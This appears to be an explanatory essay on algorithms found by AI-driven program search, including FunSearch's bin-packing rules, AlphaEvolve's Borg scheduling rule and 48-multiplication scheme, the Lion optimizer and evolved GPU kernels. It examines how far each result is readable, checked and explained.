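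The copy in Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, had changed again by July 2026. On processors with an instruction for computing the CRC32 checksum quickly, Abseil now uses it to reduce each half of the key to 32 bits, then multiplies once at the end. The comments give reasons for most choices. For example, K appears in both factors so that neither can be zero. This version also has a rotation, by the length of the key, so that the length affects the upper 32 bits, which CRC32 leaves empty.

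These explanations aren't a guarantee either. Each output bit of a CRC is an exclusive-or of certain input bits, so the seed changes the checksums of all keys in the same way. Two 16-byte keys therefore collide for every seed if their second halves are identical and their first halves have the same checksum. The 2^64 possible first halves fall into groups of 2^32 that collide with one another. The designers understood how their function works and gave up protection against chosen keys.

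A hash function can be difficult to replace because programs may store its values or rely on them, as one Hacker News commenter warned. Abseil's developers had varied the seed, partly to prevent this, so they could try a routine that nobody fully understood and later remove it.

### The four questions for AlphaDev's hash

1. Readable: yes. The routine consists of a rotation, two additions, one multiplication and two exclusive-ors.
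2. Checked: only statistically, on inputs that partly overlapped with those used in the search, and then in production.
3. Correctness explained: the same key always gives the same value within a run, which is obvious from the code. There is no published explanation of how well it spreads keys, and the colliding pairs show that for some keys it spreads them badly.
4. Performance explained: yes for the time to compute the hash, which needs one multiplication instead of two. The speed of a whole table also depends on collisions, and so on the keys.

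## Packing and scheduling rules written by language models under search

AlphaDev built its sorting and hash routines from processor instructions. FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), two later systems from Google DeepMind, use language models to write ordinary source code, often short Python functions with named variables. Their developers argue that such code is easier to understand than other products of machine learning. Specialists who analyzed some of the functions found them easy to read but hard to explain.

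### The loop that both systems share

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how FunSearch works. The user supplies an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates, and a simple starting program. Usually there is also a skeleton, fixed code around the one function that the search may change. Then the loop runs:

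1. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
2. The language model writes the next version.
3. The evaluator runs it on a set of test problems and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
4. FunSearch stores the surviving version with its score, and later prompts can draw on it.

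FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs to avoid getting stuck. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from the best program of a surviving one. The published results took about a million samples from Codey, a Google model trained on code.

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop as FunSearch, with stronger models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it can change hundreds of lines, where FunSearch changed 10 to 20, and that it needs only thousands of samples. They call it a superoptimization agent and trace the idea back to the 1980s.

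The search selects programs only by their score. A model may add a comment explaining why its change should help, but the search doesn't check whether the comment is true. The scoring function is also hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of specialists working with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

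### FunSearch's packing rule

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before it sees the next, using as few bins as possible. The two standard rules are first fit, which picks the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which picks the fullest bin with enough room.

FunSearch started from the best-fit heuristic. The skeleton gives the scoring function the item's size and the space left in each bin that can hold the item, then puts the item in the bin with the highest score. A bad function can therefore waste space but cannot overfill a bin.

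Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, reprint one of the shorter functions that FunSearch found:

```
score = 1000 * np.ones(bins.shape)
score -= bins * (bins - item)
index = np.argmin(bins)
score[index] *= item
score[index] -= (bins[index] - item)**4
return score
```

The gap is the space that would remain in a bin after the item goes in. The first line gives every bin 1,000 points. The second subtracts the bin's current free space times the gap. The third finds the fullest bin, the fourth multiplies that bin's score by the size of the item, and the fifth subtracts the fourth power of the bin's gap from its score.

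Suppose that bins hold 150, items range from 20 to 100, and an item of size 40 arrives. One open bin has 100 left and an empty bin is available. The table shows what happens when the fullest bin has 45 left, and when it has 60 left instead:

| Space left | Gap | Score after line 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (fullest bin) | 5 | 775 | 30,375 |
| 60 (fullest bin) | 20 | −200 | −168,000 |
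| 100 | 60 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| 150 (empty) | 110 | −15,500 | −15,500 |

When the fullest bin has 45 left, the item goes into it, as under best fit. When that bin has 60 left, the item goes into the bin with 100 left. Romera-Paredes and colleagues explain that the rule uses the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, which avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

This accounts for the second and fifth lines. The other choices are harder to justify:

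- The 1,000 would make no difference if it were only added to every bin. It matters because the fourth line multiplies it for the fullest bin, which gives that bin a bonus of 39,000 points when the item has size 40.
- The multiplication by item size raises the largest gap that counts as tight. In the example, with another bin at 100, the limit is 11. Without the fourth line it would be 8. Neither number appears in the code, and no published argument says why the bonus should grow with the size of the item.
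- The exponent 4 makes the penalty steep, but so would 3 or 5.

Sim and colleagues used an automatic tool to retune the rule's constants, 1,000 and 4, on new lists of items from the same distribution. The retuned rule did slightly worse on all four standard test sets, so the original constants are hard to improve, though no one has derived them.

The rule can also leave a gap that no item can fill, which it was supposed to prevent. If two bins each have 55 left when the item of size 40 arrives, the penalty applies only to the first, which scores −43,625. The second keeps its 175 points and gets the item, leaving a gap of 15.

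### AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory while it still has free processors can take no more jobs, and its processors are stranded. The problem resembles bin packing with two sizes per item. AlphaEvolve evolved a scoring function from the one in use, and Novikov and colleagues print the result:

```
cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
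mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
               mem_residual / cpu_residual +
               cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

The variable names are misleading, because a residual is normally what remains. Here `cpu_residual` is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and `mem_residual` is the same for memory. Call them c and m. For a job that needs 4 processors and 8 GB, four machines score as follows:

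| Free on the machine | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −2.2 |
| 8 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 16 processors, 16 GB | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | −3.25 |
| 4 processors, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −4 |

The sum m/c + c/m measures how unevenly a job uses processors and memory. It is smallest, at 2, when c and m are equal, since (c − m)² is never negative. A job that takes equal shares of both leaves the machine's free processors and memory in the same proportion as before, so they tend to run out together and little of either is left unusable. If one share is more than about 3.7 times the other, the sum exceeds its minimum by more than 2, which is the most that c + m can contribute.

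The term c + m favours machines with plenty of room, the opposite of best fit. The last machine in the table fits the job exactly and would have no stranded resources, yet it scores lowest, below a machine that would be left unbalanced. Avoiding stranded resources doesn't explain this, and Novikov and colleagues give no other reason for the term or for the equal weights. They describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity.

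If a job requests no processors or no memory, one of the last two terms divides by zero, so the function is safe only if Borg never calls it for such a job.

### The case for code

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a rule written in a standard programming language is much easier to deploy than a neural network, which typically needs special hardware and is hard to verify. Novikov and colleagues report that Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling function over a deep reinforcement learning approach, in which a neural network would have learned the policy, because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the rejected approach in their account of the scheduler.

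The reported gains are large for so little code. Google tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling function in a simulator, on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it in all its data centres. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for splitting up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, Google's language model. This made one important kernel 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. Google made all these measurements itself.

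The argument about debugging is strong. Anyone can compute a machine's score by hand, as in the table, and find the division by zero by reading five lines. Finding a similar fault in a neural network would take many trial inputs. Predicting the rule's overall effect is harder. An engineer can work out from the code how one job will be placed, but the 0.7% figure came from simulation and measurement.

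Both systems also benefit from limits on what they may change. Borg had already decided which machines could run a job, so the function could only rank those machines. The Gemini rule changes how the kernel divides the work but not the arithmetic. AlphaEvolve had no such limits when it directly edited compiler-generated code for another kernel, so Google compared every edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts checked that the final version was correct for all inputs.

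### What specialists could explain

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) tested the claim that FunSearch's packing rules are interpretable. They asked whether someone reading the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit.

They began with c12, the longer rule behind FunSearch's published results on the standard test sets. On these sets, the percentage of bins above a theoretical minimum was:

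| Rule | OR1 | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best fit | 5.81 | 6.06 | 5.37 | 4.94 |
| short rule printed above | 5.20 | 5.12 | 4.22 | 3.84 |
| c12 | 5.30 | 4.19 | 3.11 | 2.47 |

The c12 rule uses a list of 11 cases to score each bin by the gap the item would leave in it. A gap of up to 2 scores 4, a gap of 3 scores 3, and so on down to 1 for a gap of 7. Gaps from 8 to 21 score between 0.9 and 0.98, and anything larger scores 0.99. An empty bin always leaves a gap above 21 and so scores 0.99, which means no item goes into a bin that would be left with a gap of 8 to 21. The differences among the six scores for those gaps therefore never affect the outcome. Herrmann and Pallez replaced the list with best fit for gaps under 7 and first fit for gaps over 21. The simplified rule used the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of 1,000 test lists and differed by fewer than two bins on the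 rest.

A second rule, c14, proved much harder to understand. FunSearch evolved it for bins with a capacity of 100 and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which average about 40 and include few very small ones. The rule uses a formula to score each bin, then reverses the sign of the score unless the item fits exactly. Finally, it subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, following the order of the list.

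The effect of that step is strange. Take an item of size 50 and three bins with 60, 80 and 100 left, where the last is empty. The scores depend on the order of the bins:

| Order of the bins | Score of 60 | Score of 80 | Score of 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80, 100 | −33.5 | 22.9 | 6.5 | the bin with 80 |
| 80, 60, 100 | −22.9 | −10.6 | 29.4 | a new bin |

The order of the bins is irrelevant to the packing problem. Herrmann and Pallez wrote that they could interpret the code by reading alone only up to this line. They then ran experiments comparing c14, item by item, with worst fit, which uses the emptiest open bin. The two mostly agreed, except that c14 opened a new bin when worst fit would have left a gap below about 20, a threshold that appears nowhere in the code. They concluded that a black box would have required the same analysis. Their summary is still only approximate.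 In the second row above, it would put the item in the bin with 80, leaving a gap of 30, but c14 does not.

The experiments suggested one principle behind all the rules, which Herrmann and Pallez turned into a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most a in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin that would be left with a gap of at least b, chosen by an ordinary rule such as first fit.
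3. If there is none, open a new bin.

When no item is smaller than 20, a bin with less than 20 left can't take another item, so the leftover space should be small. If many more items are coming, a bin can be left open for one that fits better. This reasoning requires small items to be rare and the list to be long. The need for a long list is consistent with c12 being worse than best fit on lists of fewer than 90 items.

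With a = 5 and b = 24, the explained rule used 0.71% fewer bins on average than c12 on the distribution for which FunSearch had evolved c12. With a = 1, b = 21 and worst fit in the second step, it beat c14 by 0.12%. All the experiments, including the choice of a and b, took a few minutes on a laptop. For the same item of size 40 and two bins with 55 left, the rule uses neither bin, which avoids the short FunSearch rule's mistake.

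The rule needs varied item sizes as well as a long list with few small items, so that an item with a better fit can arrive. If every item has size 45, a bin of 150 can hold three, but the third would leave a gap of 15, so the rule opens a new bin and uses 50% more bins than necessary. Herrmann and Pallez give a limit on such losses, about 19% for these numbers, but their argument covers only items smaller than b. c12 makes the same mistake. A reader who knows the reason for the rule can predict this failure, which is hard to see from c12's list of scores.

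Sim and colleagues tested five evolved rules and five standard ones outside the original conditions, on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall and c12 second. The short rule won outright on one dataset but came eighth overall. c14 came last on every dataset, using on average 113% more bins than the theoretical minimum, against about 6% for best fit.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand". Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that the programs are easier to read and understand than a list of numbers, which is true even of c14. Herrmann and Pallez required an understanding that can predict results and transfer to new problems. They also conceded that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs. They learned from the search that such a rule existed, although the code did not explain the principle.

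### Simplifying what a search finds

The strongest example of learning from the code itself comes from another part of the FunSearch work, on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each axis, with no three points on a line. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions, which they measure by a number called the capacity. In 2023 the best proven lower bound on the capacity was 2.2180.

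FunSearch wrote a program that raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers read it and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They checked that rotating the coordinates within any group left the result unchanged. Restricting the search to collections with this symmetry made larger cases feasible and raised the bound to 2.2202, a gain more than four times the first. The symmetry was visible in the code because it handled the grouped coordinates together, whereas c14's threshold of about 20 became apparent only when c14 was run.

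A search can also favour simple code from the start. FunSearch samples shorter programs more often, and AlphaEvolve can have a language model grade candidates for simplicity. *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers* (Willemsen, van Stein and van Werkhoven, 2026) uses a similar loop to write programs that look for the fastest settings of a kernel. Each round keeps four programs and generates 12 new ones. One of the model's three instructions is to refine and simplify a selected program. On a score that compares the search's progress over time with a baseline, the best programs improved on leading human-designed ones by 72.4% on average. The score measures tuning performance, so a simplified program survives only if it also tunes well.

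*Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) describes in words a rule for ordering database transactions, found by OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. The rule sorts transactions by fewest writes and then by length, tries each one in every position, swaps pairs to look for improvements, and finally tries a few random orders. Transactions ordered this way finished in 34% less time than with the earlier method. A specialist can recognize every step, and the stated reason for sorting by writes is that it tends to reduce conflicts. But learning how much each step contributes requires removing the steps one at a time and measuring again.

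### A multiplication scheme that anyone can check

Some search results need no explanation before people can trust them. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Strassen found a way to do it with seven. One entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method gets it by adding two of its seven products:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

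The middle terms cancel and leave the right answer. The other three entries work the same way, so multiplying out the brackets proves the scheme correct for all numbers.

For 4×4 matrices, the usual method takes 64 multiplications, and using Strassen's method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that can include the square root of −1). Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Each of the 16 entries in the answer could contain any of 256 products of an entry from each matrix, so checking the scheme means working out 4,096 coefficients. Of these, 64 must be 1 and the rest 0. A computer can do this exactly in moments.

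The saving grows when the scheme is applied to blocks within blocks. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, applying it at five levels takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The scheme can also multiply real matrices, but each of its complex multiplications generally requires several real ones, which cancels that gain.

AlphaEvolve found the scheme by evolving a program that searched for it, an approach that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls "search mode". The program started with random coefficients and adjusted them step by step to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve's changes added random noise, occasionally replaced values with random ones, and pushed the coefficients toward whole and half numbers. Rounding them then made the scheme exact. This accounts for the form of the coefficients but doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough or whether 47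 would be.

### The four questions for the evolved rules and the multiplication scheme

| | FunSearch's short packing rule | AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | 48-multiplication scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | yes | yes, despite the variable names | yes, as a long list of sums and products |
| Checked | the skeleton rules out invalid packings, but the quality is statistical | Borg offers only valid machines, and Google measured the quality in a simulator and in use | exactly, by expansion |
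| Correctness explained | yes, by the skeleton | yes, if the job requests both processors and memory | each term cancels, but no one has explained why such a scheme exists |
| Performance explained | partly, for long lists with few small items, but not the 1,000, the 4 or the scaling by item size | the balance terms yes, the preference for emptier machines no | yes for the number of multiplications, but real speed also depends on additions and memory |

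## Lion and other training methods found by search

The packing and scheduling rules do their job directly, whereas a training method produces another program, a neural network. In 2023 a search at Google found a six-line training rule named Lion. Eight months later, a different group explained part of why it works.

### What an optimizer does

A neural network computes its output using a long list of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step runs the network on a batch of examples, sums up its errors in a single number called the loss, and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise with each weight. The optimizer is the rule that uses gradients to update the weights. The simplest one subtracts the gradient times a small number, the learning rate, from the weights. If the loss is (w − 3)² and w is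 5, the gradient is 4, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 4.6.

AdamW, long the standard choice for large networks, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (the momentum) and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight whose gradients keep changing sign changes in small steps. It also shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step (weight decay).

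### A search over short training programs

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a better optimizer among short programs. Each candidate program receives the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables with no preset purpose. It consists of simple assignments that can use any of more than 40 mathematical functions.

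The search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each cycle it picked two programs at random, copied the better one, changed the copy and deleted the oldest program. A change could insert a statement, delete one, or alter one variable or constant. Each program was scored by the accuracy of a very small network that it could train within 20 minutes on one of Google's AI chips. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but ran only about a tenth of them, because a quick check filtered out programs that were broken or equivalent to earlier ones. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days. A purely random search of two million programs found nothing as good as AdamW.

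A program that does well on the small test job may do poorly on the real training jobs, which could be more than 10,000 times larger. In some runs, the score on the test job kept rising while results on a job 500 times larger got worse. Chen, Liang and colleagues therefore tried the best programs on jobs 10 and then 100 times larger, and dropped those that fell behind the baseline.

### From 21 statements to six

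The winning program had 21 statements before it returned its result. An automatic pass removed those that didn't affect the output and left 12. People did the rest:

| In the 12-statement program | What people did |
|---|---|
| square m, take the root, divide m by the result | replaced all three with the sign function, sign(m) |
| set m to the hyperbolic cosine of the update | deleted it, because the next step overwrites m |
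| clip the gradient and take its arcsine | deleted both after seeing no loss of quality |
| keep two stored variables, m and v | merged them into one |

The first two changes don't affect what the program computes, but the other two do. The merger combines two steps, in which the program computes m = 0.1g + 0.9v, where g is the gradient, and then replaces v with −0.109g + 1.109m. Together these give 0.002g + 0.998v. Chen, Liang and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which makes the coefficient of v 0.99. Their version therefore averages gradients over about 100 steps, while the original program averages over about 560. Lion is similar but not identical to the program that won the search, and the evidence for Lion comes from tests of the simplified version.

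### The rule and one step

For each weight w, with gradient g and momentum m, Lion does this:

```
c = β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
w = w − η·(sign(c) + λ·w)
m = β₂·m + (1 − β₂)·g
```

Here η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The usual values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, and m starts at 0. The table shows one step for three weights that all equal 0.5, with η = 0.01 and λ = 1:

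| | m | g | c | sign(c) | new w | new m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | −0.1 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.0188 |
| B | 0.02 | −0.3 | −0.012 | −1 | 0.505 | 0.0168 |
| C | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.485 | 0.00000001 |

For A, the momentum outweighs the new gradient, and for B, the new gradient outweighs the momentum. C's gradient is 100,000 times smaller than A's, but C moves exactly as far because taking the sign discards the size.

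Lion stores one number per weight where AdamW stores two. In one case from the paper, training an image network took at least 16 chips with AdamW and 8 with Lion.

### No specification to meet

Each of the three lines is easy to read, but they can't be checked against a specification the way a sorting routine can. An optimizer must produce a good network, and "good" has no exact definition, just as nobody can write a full specification for a hash function.

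Minimizing training loss would not be an adequate specification for an optimizer, because the real goal is accuracy on new data. Chen, Liang and colleagues trained the same image network, ViT-B/16, with both Lion and AdamW on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. AdamW reached a lower training loss, 0.61 against Lion's 0.75, but Lion's network correctly classified 77.4% of images that neither network had seen, compared with 75.5% for AdamW's.

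That leaves only results, and Lion's vary. When trained on the photographs in batches of 32,000, a network using Lion was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than one using AdamW. Chen, Liang and colleagues expect Lion to have no advantage with batches smaller than 64. When they trained language models of up to 7.5 billion weights on a very large body of text, Lion's models predicted text as well as the baseline optimizer's and scored slightly higher on a set of language tasks.

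"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" also suggests a reason for Lion's better accuracy. Taking the sign adds noise, which may steer training toward regions where small changes in the weights matter little, and networks in such regions often do better on new data. When random noise was added to the finished weights of the ViT-B/16 networks, the average loss was 1.37 for Lion's and 3.74 for AdamW's. This supports the claim that Lion reaches such regions, at least for one network, but it doesn't show that taking the sign is the cause.

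"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" reports a more direct test of whether Lion needs two different coefficients. Replacing β₁ and β₂ with a single value lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 to 1.3 points. This shows that the difference matters but doesn't explain why.

### The explanation that came later

In October 2023, Chen (a different Chen), Liu and colleagues showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* that Lion with weight decay λ minimizes the loss subject to every weight lying between −1/λ and 1/λ, a constraint nobody had put into the search.

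Two lines are enough to show where the limit comes from:

1. If w > 1/λ, then λ·w > 1, so sign(c) + λ·w is positive whatever the gradients are.
2. Lion subtracts η times that positive number, so w goes down.

By the same argument, Lion pushes up any weight below −1/λ. With λ = 10, the limit is 0.1. For a weight of 0.5, λ·w is 5, so the bracket in Lion's second line is 4 or 6, both positive. Each step multiplies a weight's excess over the limit by at most 1 − η·λ. A weight inside the limits can't leave them if η·λ is at most 1.

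AdamW's decay also shrinks any sufficiently large weight, whatever the gradients are. With the usual coefficients of 0.9 and 0.999 for its two averages, the first divided by the square root of the second never exceeds about 7.3, so this happens to any weight with magnitude above 7.3/λ. In Lion, the sign limits the gradient's influence to 1 in every step, so the threshold is 1/λ.

Experimental results match this. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained an image network with λ = 10, and after about 200 steps its weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1. With λ = 20 the weights settled between −0.05 and 0.05, and with no weight decay they kept growing.

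The other half of the claim is that Lion lowers the loss once the weights are inside the limits. The loss can rise for a while, because momentum carries the weights past low points. Chen, Liu and colleagues instead found a quantity that never rises when the steps are very small. For Lion, up to scaling, it is the loss plus a positive constant times the sum of |m| + λ·w·m over all weights. Inside the limits, λ·w is between −1 and 1, so no term of the sum is negative, and every term is 0 when the momentum is 0. Minimizing this quantity therefore also minimizes the loss within the limits.

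For example, suppose the loss is (x − 1.5)² + y², which is lowest at x = 1.5 and y = 0. With λ = 0.5 the limits are −2 and 2, so the best point is allowed and Lion moves toward it. With λ = 1.5 the limit is 0.667, and x stops there with a loss of 0.69. The sign of the gradient at that point is −1, which would push x higher, but λ·x is exactly 1, so the two cancel.

A weight strictly inside the limits cannot stop in this way. Unless c is exactly 0, its sign is 1 or −1 and the weight moves. With a fixed learning rate, Lion ends up hovering around a good point at a distance that depends on η, and the proof for steps of realistic size has an error term proportional to η. This is a good reason to lower the learning rate toward the end of training.

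### What the explanation leaves open

The result gives a meaning to λ, a setting that people had tuned by trial. A large λ restricts the solution, which may improve performance on new data while raising the training loss. The ViT-B/16 result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't by itself prove it.

The limits hardly matter for some uses of Lion. In the language-model experiment with 7.5 billion weights, Chen, Liang and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which put the limits of ±1/λ at −100 and 100. Ordinary weights are far smaller than that, so the limits did not affect Lion's results in that experiment.

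The theory also doesn't predict when Lion will beat its rivals. It covers a family of rules, each with a different function in place of the sign and a different limit on the weights. When Chen, Liu and colleagues compared some of these rules, the sign did best for an image network built as a transformer (the design behind today's language models) and for the language model GPT-2. For ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the order was reversed. The same kind of proof applies to all of these rules, so it can't explain the ranking. The researchers conjecture that Lion suits transformers because the search tested its candidates on transformers.

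They also admit that they found their decreasing quantity by working backwards "with some guesswork", and that they lack a "physical intuition" for it. They consider it unexplained, too, that a search that made no use of theory found a rule with such a tidy theory. Perhaps the ingredients it could combine made sound rules likely.

The explanation of Lion has still been useful for studying another optimizer, which a benchmark score for Lion would not have been. Muon is a human-designed optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) uses a proof modeled on the one for Lion to show that Muon with weight decay limits how far each of these matrices can stretch its input.

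### Lion in recent comparisons

The tests of 2025 and 2026 put Lion close to AdamW for language models, usually a little behind, and newer methods ahead of both.

In *LionMuon* (2026), AdamW reached a lower loss than Lion in both sets of runs, 3.553 against 3.566 and 2.869 against 2.893, though the first gap is smaller than the spread in AdamW's own result. The paper's optimizer alternates between Lion and Muon steps for the weight matrices and uses AdamW for the remaining weights. Using Lion for those weights too raised the loss by about 0.04.

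Lion also needs a more carefully chosen learning rate than AdamW. *PowerStep* (2026) trained GPT-2-Medium and Qwen3-8B with several optimizers. Lion's loss came close to AdamW's at the lower learning rate that Lion's inventors recommend, but training with Lion became unstable at the rate that suited AdamW. This is unsurprising, because Lion moves every weight by about η at each step, while AdamW takes smaller steps for weights with noisy gradients. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) also describes the learning rate as important for Lion.

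AdamW's leading rivals are now SOAP and Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) trained models with billions of weights on trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) and found that both consistently beat AdamW. They stayed stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse. The study did not include Lion. Lion's search could hardly have found either method because, as Chen, Liang and colleagues note, their list of functions lacked the tools for advanced methods of this kind.

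Such rankings deserve some suspicion, because a new optimizer can win a benchmark when its rival is badly tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 optimizers and measured speedups very different from the published ones. Muon's reported speedup over AdamW had ranged from 1.1 times to 2 times or more. Some of the larger figures came from comparisons that gave AdamW a low learning rate or stopped before the learning rate had fallen to its final value.

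### Training code and kernels written by AI systems

Later searches have changed both the training rule and the kernels underneath it, and explanations for the gains are scarce.

*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolved optimizer that uses the sign, combined with scaling like AdamW's. The search switched off a standard correction for running averages starting at zero, and switched on a warm-up that begins with small steps. The paper suggests that the warm-up does the same job as the correction. The evolved averages are also much shorter than AdamW's, with a second coefficient of 0.936 instead of the usual 0.999. An average with 0.999 spans about 1,000 steps, but the test runs lasted only 500. This favored a shorter average, and the advantage may disappear in a real training run. The paper recommends longer tests. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has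 confirmed them yet.

Kernels are the programs that do the arithmetic of training and running a neural network on graphics processors (GPUs). *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write kernels in a loop like AlphaEvolve's. The system sorts working kernels into 64 groups by how they use memory, organize the calculation and coordinate parallel work, and keeps the fastest in each group. On 111 standard tasks, the kernels ran on average 2.32 times as fast as PyTorch, the usual software. The geometric mean, which is less affected by a few huge gains, was 1.38, and there was no speedup on about three in ten tasks.

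One kernel encodes the positions of words in Llama 3.2, a language model with about a billion weights. Within ten rounds the system had made the kernel 7.9 times as fast, which cut the time for one pass through the model from 0.413 to 0.38 seconds. The operation had taken only about 9% of the original time, so removing it entirely would have saved little more. Wiedemann and colleagues report these timings but don't say which change made the kernel faster.

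The reason for a different kernel is known because a person supplied it. For softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, a user told the system to reduce the load on a GPU's special units for functions such as exponentials. The result ran 1.7 times as fast as the version in Intel's hand-optimized library. Without such a hint, the system's kernel for one matrix multiplication took almost three times as long as the library's.

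They also tuned kernels for two Intel GPUs and ran each kernel on the other GPU. On 70% of the tasks, the kernel tuned for a GPU outperformed the one tuned for the other. Some of the gain therefore comes from fitting a particular chip, although the test doesn't identify which features matter.

Alongside the kernels, the system evolves written advice for the language model, such as which kind of bottleneck to attack first. It ranks each version of the advice by the fastest kernel that came out of it, so wrong advice can survive if it happened to precede a fast kernel. The advice looks like an explanation, but it is not evidence of why the kernel is fast.

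Checking is also looser here than for sorting routines, because GPU arithmetic rounds and the outputs need not match exactly. Earlier work accepted any output within 0.01 of the right one, so a kernel that returned 0 where the answer was 0.005 would pass. Wiedemann and colleagues require 99% of the outputs to be within 1% of the right value. Of 229 kernels that an earlier project had published, 53 failed this stricter test.

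### A readable recipe and an unreadable network

The example training loop in the Lion paper has eight lines, and Lion adds six. These 14 lines specify each step that turns data into a trained network, but a reader can understand all of them and still know almost nothing about the network.

Chen, Liang and colleagues trained the language model with 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3 million, which makes 100,000 steps. At each step Lion moved every weight up or down, for a total of about 750 trillion updates. Each update is completely explained by whether a weighted average of the gradients was positive or negative, but this doesn't explain what a weight contributes to the model's answers or whether those answers are right. The theorem establishes only that the finished model's weights tend toward the range from −100 to 100, which is equally true of good models and useless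 ones.

Someone who reads a sorting routine is reading the code that does the sorting. Training code instead produces the program that people will use, and much of what that program does comes from the data. The same 14 lines would produce very different models if run on medical textbooks or on insults.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls Lion "interpretable", which is a fair description of its update rule. This is an advantage over earlier attempts in which researchers trained one neural network to act as the optimizer for another, so that neither the optimizer nor the trained network was readable. But a better or clearer optimizer doesn't make the trained network any less opaque, and neither does a faster kernel. After the new kernel went into Llama 3.2, the check on the whole model was that it gave identical results on one simple query.

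### The four questions for Lion and the networks it trains

| | Lion's rule | A network trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | yes | no, its weights are billions of numbers without labels |
| Checked | only on benchmarks, since there is no full specification | only on sample tasks |
| Correctness explained | partly: for small enough steps it lowers the loss while keeping weights between −1/λ and 1/λ | no |
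| Performance explained | lower memory use, yes; accuracy, only by conjecture | no, a score shows how well it does and not why |

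## What people overseeing AI-designed AI need to understand

People set up the search that found Lion and simplified the winning program by hand. AI systems now do more of this kind of work themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

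Anthropic rated AI's role in its AI research on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At AL0, AI takes no part. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, solve it and deploy the solution without human involvement. Anthropic rated more than 90% of its AI research at AL3 or AL4 and none at AL5.

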